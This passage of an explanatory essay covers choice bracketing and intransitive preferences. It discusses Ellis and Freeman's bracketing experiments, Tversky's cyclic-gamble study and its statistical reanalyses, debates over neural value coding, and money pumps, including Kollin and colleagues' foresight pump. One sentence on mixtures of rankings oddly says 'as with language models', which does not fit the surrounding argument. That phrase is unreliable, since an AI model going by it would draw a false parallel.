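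Choosing A and D shows that someone doesn't bracket broadly, but it doesn't show that they bracket narrowly, and other choices show even less. In *Revealing choice bracketing*, Ellis and Freeman (2024) designed experiments that test each person for both broad and narrow bracketing. Participants made decisions with one or two parts, and only the total counted. A narrow bracketer should choose the same thing whenever the same part comes up, whatever the other part is. A broad bracketer should choose the same total whenever the same totals are available, however the experimenters divide the decision.

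Ellis and Freeman's 2023 draft describes an experiment in which participants divided money between two strangers. In one part, they divided $16. Those the draft classifies as narrow bracketers gave the strangers $7.75 and $8.25 on average. The broad bracketers gave them $14 and $2, but gave the same strangers $0 and $12 in the other part, so each received $14 in total. An observer who saw only the $16 part would have drawn the wrong conclusion about who cared about equality.

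In the published 2024 version of the paper, 40–43% of participants were consistent with narrow bracketing and 0–16% with broad bracketing, depending on the experiment. Many people were consistent with neither, so Ellis and Freeman also looked for the model that best described each person, allowing for mistakes and for how much behaviour each model permits. Narrow bracketing best described 74%. The 2023 draft gives the same figure, along with 13% for broad bracketing and 6% for cases in between, while a 2020 draft gives 73%, 14% and 5%. People therefore seem to bracket narrowly either fully or hardly at all, which suggests a rule of thumb more than a partial failure to combine their choices.

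In an experiment where participants bought imaginary goods with known values, those who decided each part of a two-part decision separately (narrow bracketers) earned $1.34 less on these decisions than those who considered both parts together (broad bracketers). Encouraging people to examine both parts made more of them do so, but had little effect on how many bracketed broadly. In one version of the online experiment, about a quarter of the narrow bracketers had seen enough information to combine the parts, so inattention can't fully explain narrow bracketing.

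### How the loss depends on the starting point

A narrow bracketer has to assume something about the decisions she isn't looking at. *Reference-dependent choice bracketing* (Vorjohann, 2023) models her as evaluating each decision with all the others held at a reference point, such as what she is used to, and then adding up the results. She judges any single change from the reference point correctly, but misjudges several changes made together.

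A shopper who values each item separately can buy too little or too much. Suppose a meal of pasta with sauce is worth £10 to her, plain pasta is worth £1 and sauce alone is worth nothing. If her reference point is an empty cupboard, she values pasta at £1 and sauce at £0, so she won't buy both for £6, even though the meal is worth more. If she is used to having both, she values each item by what she would lose without it, which is £10 for the pasta and £9 for the sauce. When both have run out, she might therefore pay £19 for a meal worth £10.

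If she updates her reference point after each purchase, she will no longer overpay, but she can still end up with an empty cupboard. At £3 each, neither item is worth buying first, so she buys nothing.

### Cycles in choices between gambles

Evaluating differences locally can also make preferences cyclic, as Tversky's theorem about transformed differences implies. His 1969 paper tested whether this happens with five gambles:

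| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw each gamble's chance of winning as the shaded part of a wheel, with no numbers. The shaded parts of neighbouring gambles look almost the same, so someone who ignores small differences takes the larger prize and prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e. The difference in probability between a and e is obvious, and the same person may prefer e.

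Tversky held a preliminary session with 18 students and selected eight whose answers suggested that they might choose this way. He then showed them each pair 20 times. Most of the eight tended towards the predicted cycle. None had noticed it, and some asked to see the records of their choices. Because he selected the participants, the experiment shows that such cycles might occur but not how common they are.

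People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so a cycle in someone's most frequent choices may be due to chance. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed in 1985 that Tversky had used the wrong statistical test to check for this, and they found a significant violation of transitivity for only one of his eight subjects.

Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober went further in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). They argued that, as with language models, a mixture of transitive rankings could produce even a real cycle in the most frequent choices. For example, someone who is equally likely to have the ranking abc, bca or cab on any occasion chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a two-thirds of the time each. There is a limit to how strong such a cycle can be. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three choices, so

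P(a over b) + P(b over c) + P(c over a) ≤ 2

If the person made each choice 75% of the time, the three probabilities would sum to 2.25, and no mixture of rankings could explain the choices. Regenwetter and colleagues applied tests of this kind to Tversky's data and reconsidered more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They found that much of the evidence for intransitive preferences was consistent with transitive preferences that vary.

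People's choice percentages can be consistent with varying rankings even if the people don't have such rankings. Suppose someone prefers a to b, b to c and c to a half the time, and has the reverse preferences the other half. They choose each option in each pair 50% of the time, so their percentages pass the test even though their preferences are never transitive. Michael Birnbaum argued in 2011 that researchers should look at which answers people give together, which percentages for separate pairs don't show.

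### Whether people calculate values at all

These experiments don't show how people arrive at their choices. Ivo Vlaev, Nick Chater, Neil Stewart and Gordon Brown (2011), in *Does the Brain Calculate Value?*, arrange theories of this process along a spectrum. At one end, the brain gives each option a value and picks the option with the highest. In the middle, it calculates values that depend on the other options. At the far end, it only compares options and may never calculate a value at all. They argue that the evidence has moved researchers towards theories based on comparison.

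In an experiment that Vlaev and Chater published with Ben Seymour and Raymond Dolan in 2009, participants could pay to avoid electric shocks. The price they offered depended strongly on how painful other recent shocks had been and how much cash they had just received, but not on their overall wealth. A person with a stable exchange rate between pain and money should have offered about the same price each time.

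Recordings from monkeys suggest the opposite. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad (2006) let monkeys choose between different amounts of two juices, and found neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, whose activity rose or fell with the value of a juice. In 2008, they reported that the response to one juice generally didn't depend on which other juice was available, as one would expect if the brain put separate options on a common scale. Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv (2021) dispute this reading in *The Case Against Economic Values in the Orbitofrontal Cortex*. They argue that neural activity can change with value without representing it, and that an animal can learn directly from results which action to take, without storing a value for each option.

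Even if these neurons represent value, they don't establish a global utility function. Padoa-Schioppa found in 2009 that they adjust to the range of values on offer, so the same increase in activity represents a larger difference in value when the range is wider. Activity levels from two days might then be no more comparable than the numbers on the commuter's local scales.

### Money pumps

Philosophers often argue that cyclic preferences are irrational because they expose an agent to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves it where it started but with less money. Suppose someone has the cycle that Tversky predicted and owns gamble a. She pays one cent to exchange it for e, which she prefers, then one cent each to exchange e for d, d for c, c for b, and b for a. After five trades she has gamble a again and is five cents poorer.

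The pump works only if someone offers these trades in the right order and she keeps accepting them. She could stop as soon as she notices the pattern. If her preferences are transitive but vary over time, a seller can't predict which trades she will accept. A patient seller could still sell her b for a on one day and a for b on another. She would lose money, though each trade would give her what she wanted at the time.

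Looking ahead is only a partial defence. An agent that foresees the whole series can refuse the first trade, but in one version foresight itself leads to the loss.

### A pump that works on agents with foresight

Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) discuss this version in *Bracketing Cluelessness* as an objection to their own theory, which is about moral choices with unpredictable effects. A donor choosing between malaria nets and treats for sick children may have no idea which is better for people in the distant future. On their theory, she should set aside the people for whom she can't tell which option is better and decide based on the rest.

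They give an example with two people and an event whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1. The numbers show how good each option is for each person:

| Option | First person | Second person, if the event happens | Second person, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| b | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| c | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The donor can't tell whether a or b is better for the second person, so she ignores that person and prefers a. For the same reason, she prefers b to c. But c is better than a for the second person whether or not the event happens, and the second person gains more than the first person loses, so she prefers c to a. Her preferences are cyclic because she ignores different people in different comparisons. An agent that ignores only features with the same value in both options doesn't have this problem.

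Suppose the donor starts with a and knows that she will get up to three offers:

1. She can exchange a for a⁻, which is slightly worse than a for both people, and stop.
2. If she refuses, she can exchange a for b and stop.
3. If she refuses again, she can exchange a for c or keep a.

She works backwards from the last offer, where she would choose c over a. At the second offer, she is therefore choosing between b and c, and would take b. So at the first offer, she is choosing between a⁻ and b. She prefers a to b, and a⁻ is nearly as good as a, so she takes a⁻. This leaves both people worse off than under a, which she could have kept by refusing every offer.

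Philosophers have proposed several ways out. A resolute agent chooses a plan at the start and sticks to it. It would never choose a⁻, because refusing every offer is a better plan. But that plan requires it to keep a at the last offer, when it prefers c, and Kollin and colleagues doubt that an agent has good reason to do this. Under Arif Ahmed's self-regulation, the agent works out which final results are acceptable, then makes sure at each step that it can still reach at least one of them. This also avoids the pump, though it may fail in other cases.

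Kollin and colleagues prefer to bracket whole plans. The donor first compares plans without setting anyone aside, and rejects any plan that would at some point require her to choose something definitely worse than what another workable plan offers. This eliminates a⁻, because c is better overall and still available. It also eliminates keeping a to the end, because c is better than a at the last offer. The remaining plans lead to b and c. She sets aside the second person only at this stage, and chooses b because it is better for the first.

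This method can't end in a pump, because the first step removes every plan that would lead to one. But the donor now ends up with b even though a direct comparison would favour a⁻. Kollin and colleagues accept this because they think comparisons that count everyone should take priority. They aren't confident that their method is the best one, and suspect it may sometimes fail to recommend gathering useful information. The method also requires the agent to know the whole tree of future offers and compare plans within it, which is the kind of work that deciding one choice at a time was meant to avoid.

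### When it pays to think more broadly

A narrow bracketer is certain to lose when her choices form a dominated combination, as with A and D. She loses nothing if her preferences are additive, or if her absolute risk aversion is constant and the risks are independent. In other cases she may lose, depending on which decisions she faces and how the gambles turn out.

People can miss out on gains by refusing good gambles one at a time. *Choice bracketing and experience-based choice* (Hadar, Danziger and Morwitz, 2021) describes a study by Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky that used an even chance of winning $2,000 or losing $500. More people accepted the gamble when they could play it five times than when they could play it once. Five plays lose money overall only if all five are losses, which has a probability of 1/32, or about 3%. Someone who refuses each play separately gives up $3,750 on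 average to avoid a 3% chance of losing $2,500. But her choice isn't dominated, because refusing never loses money, and a person who couldn't afford to lose $2,500 might be right to refuse.

In four studies, Hadar and colleagues found that people chose the option with the best average result more often when prompted to consider several choices together. They also cite earlier experiments in which people did better with narrow bracketing, or deciding one choice at a time, so considering more decisions at once doesn't always help.

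Even a certain loss may be too small to be worth preventing. If a participant in the London experiment valued her time at £12 an hour, the 10p she lost by choosing A and D was worth 30 seconds of it. If combining the gambles would have taken her longer, she was better off making the mistake. If the commuter makes 20 yes-or-no decisions in a day, checking just the 190 pairs, at ten seconds each, would take 32 minutes. At £12 an hour, that is worth doing only if it saves her more than £6.33 a day.

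Tversky and Kahneman agree that people can be justified in acting on their first view of a problem because exploring others takes effort. But they doubt that this effort explains the details of what people do. If it did, people should make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. When Rabin and Weizsäcker multiplied the hypothetical amounts by 100, the share choosing the dominated combination rose from 34% to 54%. This doesn't suggest that people put more effort into decisions that matter more, but the evidence is weak because nobody stood to lose real money in either case.

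A person can avoid many of these losses while deciding each small gamble separately, if she always takes the option with the higher average payoff. She will never choose a dominated combination, because a dominated combination always has a lower average than the one that dominates it. In the first of Tversky and Kahneman's decisions she would take B, and neither option in the second could then give her a dominated combination. The policy is unsuitable for large risks, such as leaving a house uninsured, where avoiding ruin matters more than the average payoff. Those decisions are few enough for her to consider together.
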